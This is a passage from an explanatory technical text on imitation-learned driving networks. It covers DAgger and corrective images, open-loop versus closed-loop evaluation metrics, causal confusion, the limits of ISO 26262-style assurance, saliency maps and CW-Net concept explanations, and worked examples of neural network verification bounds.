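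That comparison makes DAgger look somewhat better than it is. The error ε_N includes situations the learner reached by mistake, where steering correctly may be harder, so it may well be larger than ε. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the drive, u is close to T and the quadratic growth returns. The proof also assumes unlimited driving in each round, a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, and a strongly convex loss, meaning one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. A deep network's loss does not have that shape as a function of its weights.

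On real roads, labelling is the expensive step. Foster and colleagues note in general terms that access to an expert during learning can be costly or infeasible. With a car, somebody has to let a half-trained network drift towards the kerb, and a safety driver will rightly take over just before the situations where labels would be most useful. A driver who labels live has to turn a wheel that doesn't move the car, so they can't feel the effect of a correction. Someone who labels from video afterwards has to choose a curvature for every frame, and one hour at ten frames a second is 36,000 frames. The retrained network then gets into new situations, which also have to be labelled.

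### Corrective images instead of corrective driving

NVIDIA's group used an easier method, which Pomerleau had already used for ALVINN, and created the off-course images artificially. Bojarski and colleagues warned in 2016 that a car steered by a network trained only on human driving would slowly drift off the road. Their recording car therefore had cameras on the left and right as well as in the centre. The left camera films roughly what the centre camera would film if the car were further left, so its images can stand in for those from a car that has drifted left.

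Software produced the views from positions between the cameras, and all the rotated views, by warping the image from the nearest camera. It treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. The group drew the size of each shift and rotation from a bell curve twice as wide as the variation measured in human drivers. The new target for each altered image was a curvature that would bring the car back to the right position and heading within two seconds.

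These corrections can be small. A car that is half a metre too far right at 20 m/s, and returns by steering left for one second and right for the next, needs a curvature of only −0.00125 in the first arc. A typical error of 0.001 is nearly as large as that, though it might look negligible in a test report.

The group found in a test on a bicycle path that shifted images were not enough. While waiting for a car it could control by computer, it put a network trained on road recordings into a Husky, a small wheeled robot. The Husky followed the path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. Bojarski and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they suspected the network had learned to recover from being too far to one side but not from pointing in the wrong direction. They added rotated views, made by sliding all the pixels of an image left or right, with matching steering corrections. After that,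 the Husky could drive on the path.

Theory partly supports this approach. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that compounding error in ordinary imitation stays limited if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible states and the expert's steering stabilises the system. PilotNet's altered images add that kind of spread artificially, but only for the car's position and heading in its lane. They don't cover arriving at a junction too fast, or another driver's reaction when the car wanders.

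### Open-loop error against closed-loop driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how well prediction error indicates driving ability. They trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, an open driving simulator, varying the amount and type of data, the loss, the network depth and other settings. They saved each network at several stages of training. Each saved version attempted 25 trips in a town and weather it had not been trained on, while an expert program controlled the speed.

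Among the half of the networks with the lowest prediction error, the correlation between mean squared steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39 in absolute value, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. Adding test recordings in which the program had deliberately disturbed the steering raised the correlation to 0.54, and also adding images from side-facing cameras raised it to 0.77. Images from off the expert's path are evidently useful for testing as well as training.

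Changing the measure of error also helped. The correlation was 0.61 for absolute error and 0.65 when the researchers checked only whether the network chose left, straight or right. Adding up errors over consecutive frames did not improve the correlation, although a steady bias to one side should be much more dangerous than errors that cancel out.

Two of the networks had similar prediction errors, and plots of their steering looked equally rough, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A large error at one bend barely changes the average error over hours of driving.

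Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the exercise with 82 model variants on 36 longer CARLA routes, averaging 1.5 km. They compared prediction errors with the Driving Score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other infractions. The left-straight-right measure that had done best in 2018 had a correlation of 0.22. A measure of relative error, which had done nearly as well in 2018, reached 0.56.

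One proposed metric gives more weight to errors on images where the network is uncertain. It estimates uncertainty from how much the network's outputs vary over several runs with random units switched off. The weighted error had a correlation of 0.69 with the Driving Score. That is a real improvement, but many of the 82 variants tested are the same network at different stages of training or with some units disabled, so they are less independent than 82 separate networks would be. On longer outdoor runs with a radio-controlled car, the plain absolute error tracked the Driving Score better than the weighted error did.

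Current benchmarks often score a planned path by rules instead of by its distance from the human's path. NAVSIM's PDM Score, for example, rates a four-second path on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. *NAVSIM* (2024) reports that this score follows closed-loop results more closely than an older open-loop score does. But the plan never affects what the network sees next, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies the first version of NAVSIM as open-loop evaluation.

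*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for methods tested both on recordings and in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA with traffic that reacts. It reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between average distance from the human's path and Driving Score across seven methods. The seven pairs of values it lists give about −0.14, but with so few methods neither figure differs reliably from zero. The PDM Score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with Driving Score across eight methods.

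One exception was SafeDrive, which had the best results of the eight methods for avoiding collisions and staying on the road but came only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving and running out of time. Another method, Hydra-NeXt, scored 65.89 or 73.86 in closed-loop driving depending on how the test protocol treated slow driving, and repeated runs of the same model can differ by about five points.

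NAVSIM's second version adds a limited form of feedback. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) first score a planner's four-second path from a real image. They then score the planner again on computer-generated images from positions up to two metres to either side of where the human driver ended up. Scores from the positions closest to the end of the planner's own path count most. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop simulation, compared with 0.83 for a single stage, while average distance from the human's path had almost no correlation. These planners received the true positions of everything around them rather than camera images, so the result doesn't show whether the generated images are good enough to test a camera network.

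A rule-based score is clearly a better guide than distance from a recorded path, but how much better seems to depend on the simulator. Aich and colleagues found that the PDM Score did worse in CARLA than in its developers' tests. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends at least one test on real recordings and one in a closed loop with reacting traffic, which seems right because neither can replace the other.

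### Causal confusion

Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier finding that a small network matched the best open-loop results on nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings, using only the car's speed and acceleration as input. The network received no images, so it could not have avoided anything. It scored well because a car's current motion is a good guide to how a human will drive over the next few seconds. For example, a car that is braking now will usually still be braking half a second later.

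A network that does have images can learn the same shortcut, called causal confusion, in which it copies a cue that accompanies the expert's action instead of the cue that causes it. A red light causes drivers to brake, which slows the car. A network that receives both the image and the car's acceleration may learn to brake whenever the car is slowing. On recordings, it will be right except in the first moments of each stop. When it drives, nobody else starts the braking, so the car never slows and runs the red light.

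The same thing can happen with steering. Suppose a network receives the previous curvature and repeats it. In a recording of 1,000 frames, the road is straight except for one bend, where the driver takes 20 frames to reach a curvature of 0.01 and 20 frames to straighten up again. The network is wrong by 0.0005 on those 40 frames and right on the other 960, so its root-mean-square error is only 0.0001. When it steers the car, it starts with a curvature of zero, keeps repeating it and misses the bend.

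The fencing and banners in Las Vegas were shortcuts too, but they were there whether a person or the network drove. In causal confusion, the cue depends on what the driver has just done, so its meaning changes as soon as the network takes over. More recordings of the same kind don't help, because they contain the same association. Cao and colleagues list causal confusion among the faults that closed-loop tests can expose but open-loop tests can't.

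One remedy is to remove the speed input, but a car needs to know its speed to brake properly, and a network that sees several past images can work out the speed anyway. DAgger deals with the cause more directly by adding examples that contradict the false rule. If the network rolls towards a red light without slowing, the expert labels that situation "brake".

### From prediction error to position on the road

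Suppose a network's average absolute curvature error is 0.0001 over 100 seconds of driving, or 1,000 frames. If the error alternates between left and right from frame to frame, a car at 30 m/s ends up less than half a metre off course after 3 km, even without correction. The average is the same if the network is perfect on 990 frames and wrong by 0.01 in the same direction on ten consecutive frames, but the car then goes 4.5 m off course in one second.

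A bound on average prediction error therefore does not limit the car's distance from the lane centre. To bound that distance in the one-line model, the developer has to know the largest error d in any state the car can reach, rather than the average over states that human drivers visited, and has to show that the network's response shrinks offsets. If d never exceeds 1 cm in either direction and a always lies between 0 and 0.9, a car that starts within 10 cm of the centre stays within 10 cm, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. A real car also has a heading and a speed, and a camera network responds to images rather than offsets, so a proof has to follow the reachable set of the network and the vehicle together.

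## Why the learned mapping is hard to inspect

If ordinary steering software misses a bend during a test drive, an engineer can look for the faulty line and correct it. A steering network has no such line, because its behavior is set by learned weights. Manufacturers also inspect safety-related code before it runs in a car, but their methods assume that somebody first wrote down what the code should do. Those methods are of little use for a network that learned to steer from examples instead of a written specification.

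### What conventional assurance relies on

A written requirement for an automatic braking function might state that the car must brake when it would cover the gap to the vehicle ahead in less than two seconds. A programmer writes "if gap < 2 × speed, then brake", and a record links this line to the requirement. A second engineer reviews the line, and a tester executes both branches by running one case in which the condition holds and one in which it doesn't. If someone later changes the 2 to 2.5, engineers can use the record to find the requirement and the tests that the change affects.

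ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, calls for this kind of inspection and coverage measurement. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) examined how well such practices suit deep networks by reviewing the literature, holding monthly workshops with experts from the Swedish car industry and surveying practitioners. The workshops confirmed their view that the standard largely conflicts with the nature of deep networks. Borg and colleagues write that code review and exhaustive coverage testing don't apply to these networks.

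Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, cite a less drastic figure from an analysis by Salay and colleagues. The analysis found that about 70 per cent of the techniques that the standard highly recommends for single software units apply to learned components, either directly or after adaptation. The two findings are compatible, because a network runs inside ordinary code that loads images, multiplies numbers and passes on the result, and reviewers can check that code as they always have. But Radlak and colleagues point out that the figure does not measure how well the techniques catch the new kinds of failure that learning introduces.

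### Examples in place of a specification

Engineers train a steering network on recorded examples instead of writing a requirement for each of its behaviours. NVIDIA's group built PilotNet this way so that engineers would not have to anticipate what matters in an image or foresee every rule for safe driving (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*).

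Training examples make a poor substitute for written requirements because each one gives the desired output for a single image, whereas a requirement about two-second gaps applies to every gap and speed. The training data do not determine the output between examples, so two networks that agree on every recorded input can steer in opposite directions when the car is 80 cm from the lane centre. Drivers also contradict each other, and training with squared error averages their responses, whereas an engineer who found two conflicting requirements would send them back to whoever wrote them.

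Writing the specification afterwards is hard too. Spanfelner and colleagues, as summarised by Radlak and colleagues, argue that it may be impossible to specify perception for automated driving completely. Rules can capture a human category such as "pedestrian" only in part, and examples have to supply the rest. A rule that a pedestrian is an upright figure with two moving legs leaves out someone in a wheelchair, a person crouching behind a car and a child on an adult's shoulders. An engineer can extend the rule to cover these cases but cannot know when the list is complete. One project that Radlak and colleagues cite had listed 1,470 hazards that could affect computer vision algorithms.

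Developers can write requirements for the data instead. Radlak and colleagues recommend including them in the documents that ISO 26262 already requires, and illustrate this with a lane-detection network. If a fifth of the images must show night driving, developers can check this by counting. But a network trained on data that meet this requirement may fail on an unlit bend, because the requirement covers the training examples and not the network's behaviour. Lane detection is also a relatively easy case, since a person can mark the correct answer on an image. Radlak and colleagues leave out end-to-end networks that go directly from raw sensor data to steering.

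### No weight belongs to a requirement

Without a list of requirements, an engineer can't trace code to them, but even a list would not help much. In the training step worked through by hand earlier, a single example changed all four adjustable numbers. In a large network, millions of examples have each slightly changed most of the weights, so no record could show which examples a particular weight is for.

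Convolution makes it even harder to isolate what a single weight does. NVIDIA's 2016 network reuses weights across the image, so an average weight takes part in about a hundred multiplications for each output, most of them at different positions. A weight that helps detect a lane marking on the left may also help detect the edge of a lorry on the right.

This makes a network awkward to repair. An engineer who changes 2 to 2.5 in the braking rule knows the steering code hasn't changed. When the NVIDIA group retrained PilotNet in Las Vegas to cope with sunshine and new banners, every adjustable weight could change, including those that had produced good driving in the rain, so the earlier tests had, strictly speaking, been run on a different function. A developer can and should rerun all the old tests on the retrained network, but can't use a code review to decide which ones are unnecessary.

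### One test can cover all the code

Coverage testing assumes that faults sit in particular lines or branches, so a tester who executes all of them has at least run all the code that could contain a fault. The program that runs a network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies max(0, z), and a single image executes every line of it. The only branch is inside the max and depends on whether z is positive or negative. Almost any image makes z positive in some units and negative in others, so one image normally takes both branches.

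The faulty three-unit network described earlier shows how little this proves. It steers by the car's offset x, and its third unit pushes the car off the road only when x is large. A test at x = 0.5 activates the first unit but not the second, so it takes both branches and runs all the code. The output, −0.003, is sensible. At x = 0.8, the same lines run with different numbers, and the car steers away from its lane.

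A tester could set a stricter requirement, such as having every unit active in at least one test, which is the idea behind neuron coverage. In the three-unit network, this would catch the fault or at least require a test beyond half a metre. In larger networks, the behaviour depends on which units are active together, and there are soon too many combinations to test them all.

### Where the opacity comes from

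Training does not favor networks in which each unit responds to one recognizable thing, so an engineer may not be able to understand a network by finding out what each unit does. If one unit responded to lane markings and another to parked cars, the engineer could read the next layer as a set of rules about markings and cars.

Suppose a network needs the car's offset p and its heading error q. It could compute each in its own unit, or it could compute p + q in one unit and p − q in another. As long as both values are positive, the next layer can recover p by adding them and halving the result, and q by subtracting and halving. Both versions steer identically and have the same loss. But in the second version no single unit represents the offset, so an engineer who disables one unit to see what it does will disturb both quantities.

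A layer can also represent more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. For example, a layer with two units and no ReLU can represent a lorry by the values (1, 0), a cyclist by (−0.5, 0.87) and roadworks by (−0.5, −0.87). To check for a feature, the next layer multiplies the two current values by that feature's own pair, adds the products and applies a ReLU. If only a lorry is present, the check for a lorry gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero. Two units are therefore enough for three features, provided that the features rarely occur together.

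When a lorry and a cyclist occur together, the values add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for both give only 0.5. A later stage that reacts only above 0.6 would miss both, although it reliably detects either one alone. An engineer could not discover this from what either unit represents, or from tests with one road user at a time.

The third difficulty is the shape of the function. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its inputs fall into regions, and within each region the output follows one linear formula. The boundaries lie where some unit switches on or off. The two-unit steering network has three regions, since it steers back from the left, goes straight in the middle, and steers back from the right. The faulty third unit adds a fourth region.

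With more inputs the number of pieces grows very quickly. A layer of n units divides a space with d inputs into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of n. For 100 units and ten inputs, the sum is about 19 trillion. Further layers can multiply the number again. For instance, the two-unit function t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0 as x reaches 1, so it has two pieces on that range. Feeding its output into a second copy gives four pieces, and ten copies in a row give 1,024 pieces from only 20 units.

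Most networks have fewer pieces than the formula allows, but even one piece is too long for a person to read. PilotNet's early images were 209 × 65 pixels with three brightness and colour values per pixel, so the linear formula for a single piece has 40,755 coefficients, one for each value. A computer can calculate these coefficients exactly for any given image, but they apply only until a change in the image switches a unit on or off.

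### Saliency maps

Inspection tools therefore give a simplified picture, such as a saliency map, which marks the parts of one image that most influence the network's output. Some methods use the coefficients just described to highlight the pixels whose brightness affects the output most. NVIDIA's group wanted a simple method that produced maps nearly as sharp as the image and ran fast enough on the computer in its test car, so it developed its own.

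The method uses feature maps, which are the grids of activations that a convolutional layer produces. Bojarski and colleagues compute the saliency map as follows:

1. In each convolutional layer, average all the feature maps into one.
2. Enlarge the averaged map of the top layer to the size of the layer below. This step runs a convolution in reverse, with every weight set to 1 and every bias to 0.
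3. Multiply the enlarged map, position by position, by the averaged map of that lower layer.
4. Enlarge the product and multiply again, layer by layer, until it has the size of the input image. Then rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1.

A strip with four positions shows the effect of the multiplication. Suppose the lower layer's averaged activations are 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, and the upper layer has only two values, 0.1 for the left half and 0.8 for the right. Enlarging the upper layer to four positions gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8, and multiplying the two layers gives 0.02, 0.09, 0.32 and 0.40. After rescaling, the values are 0, 0.18, 0.79 and 1. The second position had the strongest activation in the lower layer but ends up dark because the upper layer's value there was only 0.1. The upper layers therefore determine which region stands out, and the lower layers add its sharp outlines.

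The results on road images look reassuring. The maps highlight lane lines and the lower edges of cars, but not a nearly horizontal line of a pedestrian crossing. They highlight the parked cars that show where the road ends on a street without lane markings, and the grass at the roadside elsewhere. One map highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as the group knew, had never appeared in the training data.

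A plausible saliency map might still be wrong about what controls the steering, so Bojarski and colleagues tested the maps by shifting parts of the images. They selected all the pixels above a saliency threshold and expanded these regions by 30 pixels. Then they shifted the selected regions, the background, or the whole image sideways, fed the results to PilotNet, and measured the median change in predicted curvature across 200 images. Shifting the salient regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift and nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

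This is a better test than most saliency maps get, because it changes the input and measures the output. But the result depends on the 30-pixel margin, which the group chose by trial. In an image only 65 pixels high, that margin turns one highlighted pixel into a patch 61 pixels across. If the group applied it at that resolution, there may have been little background left to move. The median also might hardly have changed if the background had controlled the steering in 20 of the 200 images, and those 20 would matter most to a safety engineer.

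### Maps that survive the loss of the weights

A different check replaces trained weights with random numbers and draws the map again. If the map explains what the network has learned, it should change, because randomising the weights erases that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran this check on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Randomising the upper layers barely changed maps from a method called guided backpropagation, but it did change maps made from plain gradients.

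A saliency map can look like an explanation without being one. Lane lines and car outlines are where brightness changes most sharply in a road image, and even a random filter responds differently there than on plain tarmac. A method that mostly traces edges will therefore highlight lane lines and cars even when the network can't steer at all, and a human viewer will find the result sensible.

The 2017 paper on PilotNet reports no test with random weights, but part of the outcome can be predicted without one. The method computes the map from the activations of the convolutional layers and does not use the three fully connected layers, which turn those activations into a curvature. Filling all three with random numbers would therefore leave the map for any given image unchanged. Reversing the signs in the last layer would make the car steer left where it should steer right, but the map would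 still highlight the same lane markings.

The shifting test partly makes up for this because it measures the steering itself. Together with the saliency maps, it supports the claim that the highlighted regions strongly influenced PilotNet's output on typical images, but the two don't establish how the network used those regions or whether it should have. Bojarski and colleagues count it as a success that PilotNet learned to use bushes along the edge of the road, which no engineer would have thought to program. The bushes are a useful guide on most roads. The fencing and banners in Las Vegas were also useful until somebody moved them, and a saliency map doesn't distinguish such fragile cues from good ones.

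### Explanations in named concepts

A highlighted region has no label, so the viewer has to guess how the network interpreted it. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reports concepts such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" instead. The team, from MIT and the driverless-car company Motional, calls it the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net).

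CW-Net works on a planner, whose input is a list of the objects around the car, produced by a separate perception system, rather than camera images. From this list and the route, the planner generates 146 candidate trajectories, 143 with a hand-written procedure and three with a neural network. It turns each pairing of scene and trajectory into a string of numbers, called an embedding, from which a final layer scores how human-like the trajectory is. The car follows the highest-scoring trajectory. Motional trained the planner on 80 hours of expert driving.

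To add explanations, the team replaced the final scoring layer with two new parts. The first, a classifier, turns each embedding into a number for each of eight or ten concepts, depending on the version. The second, a new scoring layer, receives only these concept numbers. Training adjusts only these two parts. Half of the loss measures whether the classifier assigns the right concepts to labelled scenes, and the other half measures whether the new scoring layer picks the same trajectory as the original planner.

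Kenny and colleagues call the explanations "causally faithful" because only the concept numbers reach the scoring layer. If the planner brakes, those numbers caused it to. A saliency map is calculated alongside the decision and has no effect on it, so it may not show what caused the decision.

In simulation, the modified planner drove as well as the original, with less than one per cent difference on every measure. The concept readings were much less accurate. On held-out data, the average precision was only 23 per cent, so the classifier was usually wrong when it reported a concept. It found 77 per cent of the cases in which a concept applied. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found and has a maximum of 1, varied widely between concepts, from 0.82 for "Slow" to near zero for "Close to cyclist".

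### Three surprises on a test track

The team then drove a real car on a private track, with a safety driver behind the wheel and the concept readings on a screen. Tomov (2026) states in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's account of the work, that the planner was an earlier experimental version with notable gaps. These gaps were useful because the team wanted to see whether explanations help when a car behaves oddly.

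In one case, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver assumed the zone was the reason, but the screen showed a high reading for "Close to another vehicle". The driver manually moved the car further from the parked vehicles and switched self-driving back on. The reading fell and the car set off.

In another case the car stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The reading for "Approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked just before the stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. The team removed the cone, and the car stopped again in the same place with a very similar pattern of speeds and readings.

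In the third case, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the reading for "Close to cyclist" stayed below one per cent. The driver noticed and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the planner to receive information about cyclists. The planner had been choosing trajectories that would have hit the rider, and a separate emergency system had braked each time, which hid the fault during testing.

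MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* credits the explanations with revealing that configuration fault. The paper reports only that the low reading made the driver cautious and that engineers found the cause afterwards. Because the classifier's F1 score was near zero, a low reading could also have meant that the planner used information about cyclists in a form the classifier failed to detect. The display gave a good reason to investigate but could not have confirmed the fault.

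In the first case, with the parked vehicles, the team used an alternative version of CW-Net in which the concept classifier runs beside the original scoring layer and has no influence on the choice of trajectory. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that this version may be less faithful to the planner's reasoning. The guarantee that distinguishes CW-Net therefore did not apply to one of its three main examples, but moving the car was still a fair test of the explanation.

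### How much the concepts explain

Even in the main version, "causally faithful" is a weaker claim than it sounds. The concept numbers determine the decision, but a number need not mean what its label suggests. Whether the car is close to a cyclist now, for example, is the same for all 146 candidate trajectories. If the concept numbers were also identical for every candidate, the scoring layer would give them all the same score and could not choose. The choice must therefore depend on how the numbers differ between trajectories, and these differences probably carry information that the labels don't describe. That would also explain how the planner can drive almost exactly like the original although most of the concepts it reports don't apply.

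The explanation also doesn't cover how the network arrived at the concept. The driver can learn that the car braked because the planner registered a stopped vehicle, but not why the planner registered one on an empty stretch of track. That happened in the frozen part of the network, which is as opaque as before.

The team set out to improve people's understanding, and the evidence for that is better. In an online study, nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public watched recordings from the track and chose between two possible reasons for what the car did. After seeing the concept readings, eight of the nine and 27 of the 30 either moved to the right answer or adjusted their confidence in the right direction.

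A larger study used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas. For safety, a human drove throughout while CW-Net ran in the background, so its concept readings did not cause anything the car did. The team chose clips in which the human's driving resembled the planner's odd behaviour on the track. Fifty-one participants saw the readings, and 48 others saw only speed and steering. In surprising situations, the first group did better by about 0.6 standard deviations at predicting what the car would do and by about 1.0 at explaining its behaviour.

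In unsurprising situations, Kenny and colleagues found no significant difference and concluded that the explanations did no harm, but their figures leave some doubt. The group with explanations scored about half a standard deviation lower on understanding why the car acted as it did. With groups of this size, a difference that large has a p-value of about 0.012, which falls short of significance only after correction for multiple comparisons. A display that is usually wrong when it names a concept may well confuse people when nothing unusual is happening.

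### Does performance cost explainability?

NVIDIA's group would not expect any such method to explain the network in much detail, because it thinks high performance requires giving up fine-grained explainability. In 2020, Bojarski and colleagues gave the example of a highway bridge near their office. They write that a system with hand-written rules could handle one stretch of it but would struggle 50 m further on, where repeated repairs have left a patchwork of surfaces. PilotNet also drove credibly on a snow-covered road in New Jersey, and it is hard to imagine what the rules for that would be. If people can't state the rules they follow when driving, they won't be able to read all the rules in a system that drives well.

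Cynthia Rudin took the opposite side in a 2019 article, which Kenny and colleagues cite. She urges readers to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable ones instead. She argues that an explanation added afterwards can't match the original model everywhere, because it would then be the original model, and that it misleads where the two differ. She also disputes that interpretable models generally perform worse, at least when the inputs are already meaningful quantities.

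That last condition explains much of the disagreement. A planner that receives a list of vehicles, distances and speeds starts from meaningful quantities, whereas PilotNet starts from pixels, and the brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself. CW-Net and its original have nearly the same driving scores, but this doesn't refute the NVIDIA group's claim, which concerns fine-grained explainability. CW-Net adds about ten coarse concepts to an otherwise unchanged network. The group offers its claim as a judgement from experience and does not measure what an interpretable alternative would lose. Interpretability by design seems well worth trying for planners, but nobody has yet shown that it performs comparably for the step from pixels to objects.

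Kuwajima and colleagues, as summarised by Radlak and colleagues, rank the lack of interpretability below missing requirements and poor robustness. The fault at Motional partly supports this ranking. Engineers there would have found it without any display of concepts if someone had written and checked a requirement that the planner must receive every cyclist the perception system detects.

### Finding a wrong cue and ruling one out

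An explanation is most useful as a source of guesses to test. The driver on the test track thought the car was stopping for the cone, but the display suggested another reason. Removing the cone showed that the driver's guess was wrong. It did not prove that the displayed reason was right, since anything else still at that spot could also have caused the stop. An engineer could go further by manually setting the reading for "Approaching stopped vehicle" to a low value and checking whether the planner then picks a trajectory that keeps the car moving.

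The same approach can show that a network relies on a wrong cue. If a saliency map highlights a banner, and the steering changes when an engineer edits the banner out of the image, the network used the banner in that image. One such example is enough to show the problem, and the engineer knows what to change in the training data.

No number of such examples can prove that a network never relies on banners. If an engineer edits the banners out of 200 randomly chosen images and the steering stays the same each time, the banners could still matter in up to 1.5 per cent of similar images, at 95 per cent confidence. At 30 images a second, 1.5 per cent is about one image every two seconds. The result also doesn't cover a track with different banners. CW-Net doesn't remove these limits, because it displays only concepts that somebody labelled in advance. To rule out a dangerous output for a whole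 set of images, an engineer has to account for every piece of the network's function that the set reaches, and an explanation of one image covers only one piece.

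## Proving properties of the network alone

A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. It tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the set, or to find an input for which it doesn't. This requires no test data or explanation of the network, but someone has to specify the condition.

### Properties that need no full specification

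Engineers can often state how a network's output should behave, even though nobody can state the right curvature for every image.

A robustness property limits how far the output may move when the input changes slightly. Around a recorded input x₀ it has the form

if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ

A monotonicity property restricts the direction in which the output can change when an input changes. For example, if the gap to the vehicle ahead shrinks and nothing else changes, the braking command must not get weaker. An if-then property requires the output to stay within a given range whenever the inputs are within theirs. The earlier requirement that the two-unit steering network keep its curvature output between −0.01 and 0.01 when the vehicle is within a metre of the lane centre is an if-then property.

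That network is also robust and monotonic. Its output changes by at most 0.01 per metre of offset, so a measurement error of 10 cm changes the curvature by at most 0.001. Moving the car further right never makes the network steer further right. A verifier that checks the curvature limit over the whole range from −1 to 1 would reject the faulty three-unit version, because its curvature at x = 1 is 0.017. The verifier works from the weights, so it would find this fault even though no driver was ever at that offset.

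*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a realistic case from the aviation supplier Collins Aerospace. Three convolutional networks estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from sensor readings taken over a window of time. The robustness properties let between 2 and 16 readings vary by 5 to 40 per cent. The monotonicity properties shift readings by 5 to 20 per cent and require that a reading indicating more wear does not lengthen the predicted life. The robustness and monotonicity properties apply only around recorded points. The if-then properties require the prediction to stay in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

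A network can satisfy some of these properties and still be useless. One that predicts 500 hours for every component is perfectly robust and never violates monotonicity, so only a well-chosen if-then property would reveal the problem.

For regressors with several outputs, separate limits on each output can be both too strict and too lax. PilotNet's path consists of points one metre apart. A limit of 10 cm on the error of each point allows one point to be 10 cm too far left and the next 10 cm too far right, which makes a kink of about 11 degrees. The same limit also forbids a harmless shift of the whole path by 11 cm. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, verify networks that locate marked points on an object, such as a parked aircraft. They use a set of linear inequalities to limit the errors of all the points jointly. They report a high rate of successful proofs even at strict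 error limits where checking each point separately fails.

### One small network, several kinds of bound

All the main methods can be tried by hand on the network

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1

and the property y ≤ 1.5. The property is true. When x is negative, the second unit is off and y = x + 1, which is less than 1. From zero upwards both units are on and y = x + 1 − x = 1. The exact output range is therefore [0, 1], but nobody can work through a large network piece by piece like this, so verifiers calculate bounds.

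Interval arithmetic gives each quantity a lowest and a highest value. The first unit lies in [0, 2] and the second in [0, 1], so their difference is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. The range [−1, 2] is correct but too wide to prove y ≤ 1.5. The value 2 would require x = 1 in the first unit and x ≤ 0 in the second, but both units receive the same x, which interval arithmetic does not account for.

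Linear bounds keep that connection by enclosing each unit between two straight lines in x. The first unit equals x + 1 throughout the range, so it needs no approximation. For the second, ReLU(x) is never below αx, for any α from 0 to 1, and never above (x + 1)/2, the straight line joining its values at the two ends. The upper line gives

y ≥ x + 1 − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0

and the lower line gives

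y ≤ x + 1 − αx = 1 + (1 − α)x ≤ 2 − α

With α = 0 the range is [0, 2], which is still too wide to prove the property. With α = 1 it is [0, 1], which is exact. Any α of at least 0.5 proves the property.

Many tools instead use zonotopes, which describe a set by a centre and a sum of independent variations. Here x = e, with e between −1 and 1. The tightest zonotope for ReLU(x) is e/2 + 1/4 + e′/4, where e′ is a new variation between −1 and 1 that represents the approximation error. The output is then 3/4 + e/2 − e′/4, which lies in [0, 1.5], just enough to prove the property.

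Splitting the input range also tightens the bounds. If the verifier treats x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 separately and keeps the linear expressions, it gets y = x + 1 on the left and y = 1 on the right, which again gives exactly [0, 1]. With interval arithmetic, the same split isn't enough, because the upper bound on the right is still 2 − 0 = 2. Cutting [0, 1] in half lowers the upper bound to 1.5 on both halves. Proving y ≤ 1.01 this way would take 100 pieces on the right-hand side, and a network with five inputs that each needed 100 pieces would require ten billion.

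An exact encoding describes the network to a general-purpose solver without any approximation. It represents the second unit's output by a variable h and its on-off state by a variable s that can only be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ x, h ≤ s, h ≤ x + 1 − s

These constraints force h = 0 and x ≤ 0 when s = 0, and h = x and x ≥ 0 when s = 1. To prove that x + 1 − h ≤ 1.5, the verifier adds the opposite, x + 1 − h > 1.5, and searches for a solution. If s = 0, x would have to be greater than 0.5 but at most 0. If s = 1, the left side equals 1, which is not greater than 1.5. Neither case has a solution, so the property holds.

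### From two units to a full network

In a network with many layers, a tool first finds bounds l and u for the sum z entering each unit. If l ≥ 0 the unit simply passes z on, and if u ≤ 0 it always returns zero. Only an unstable unit, with l below zero and u above, needs approximating:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

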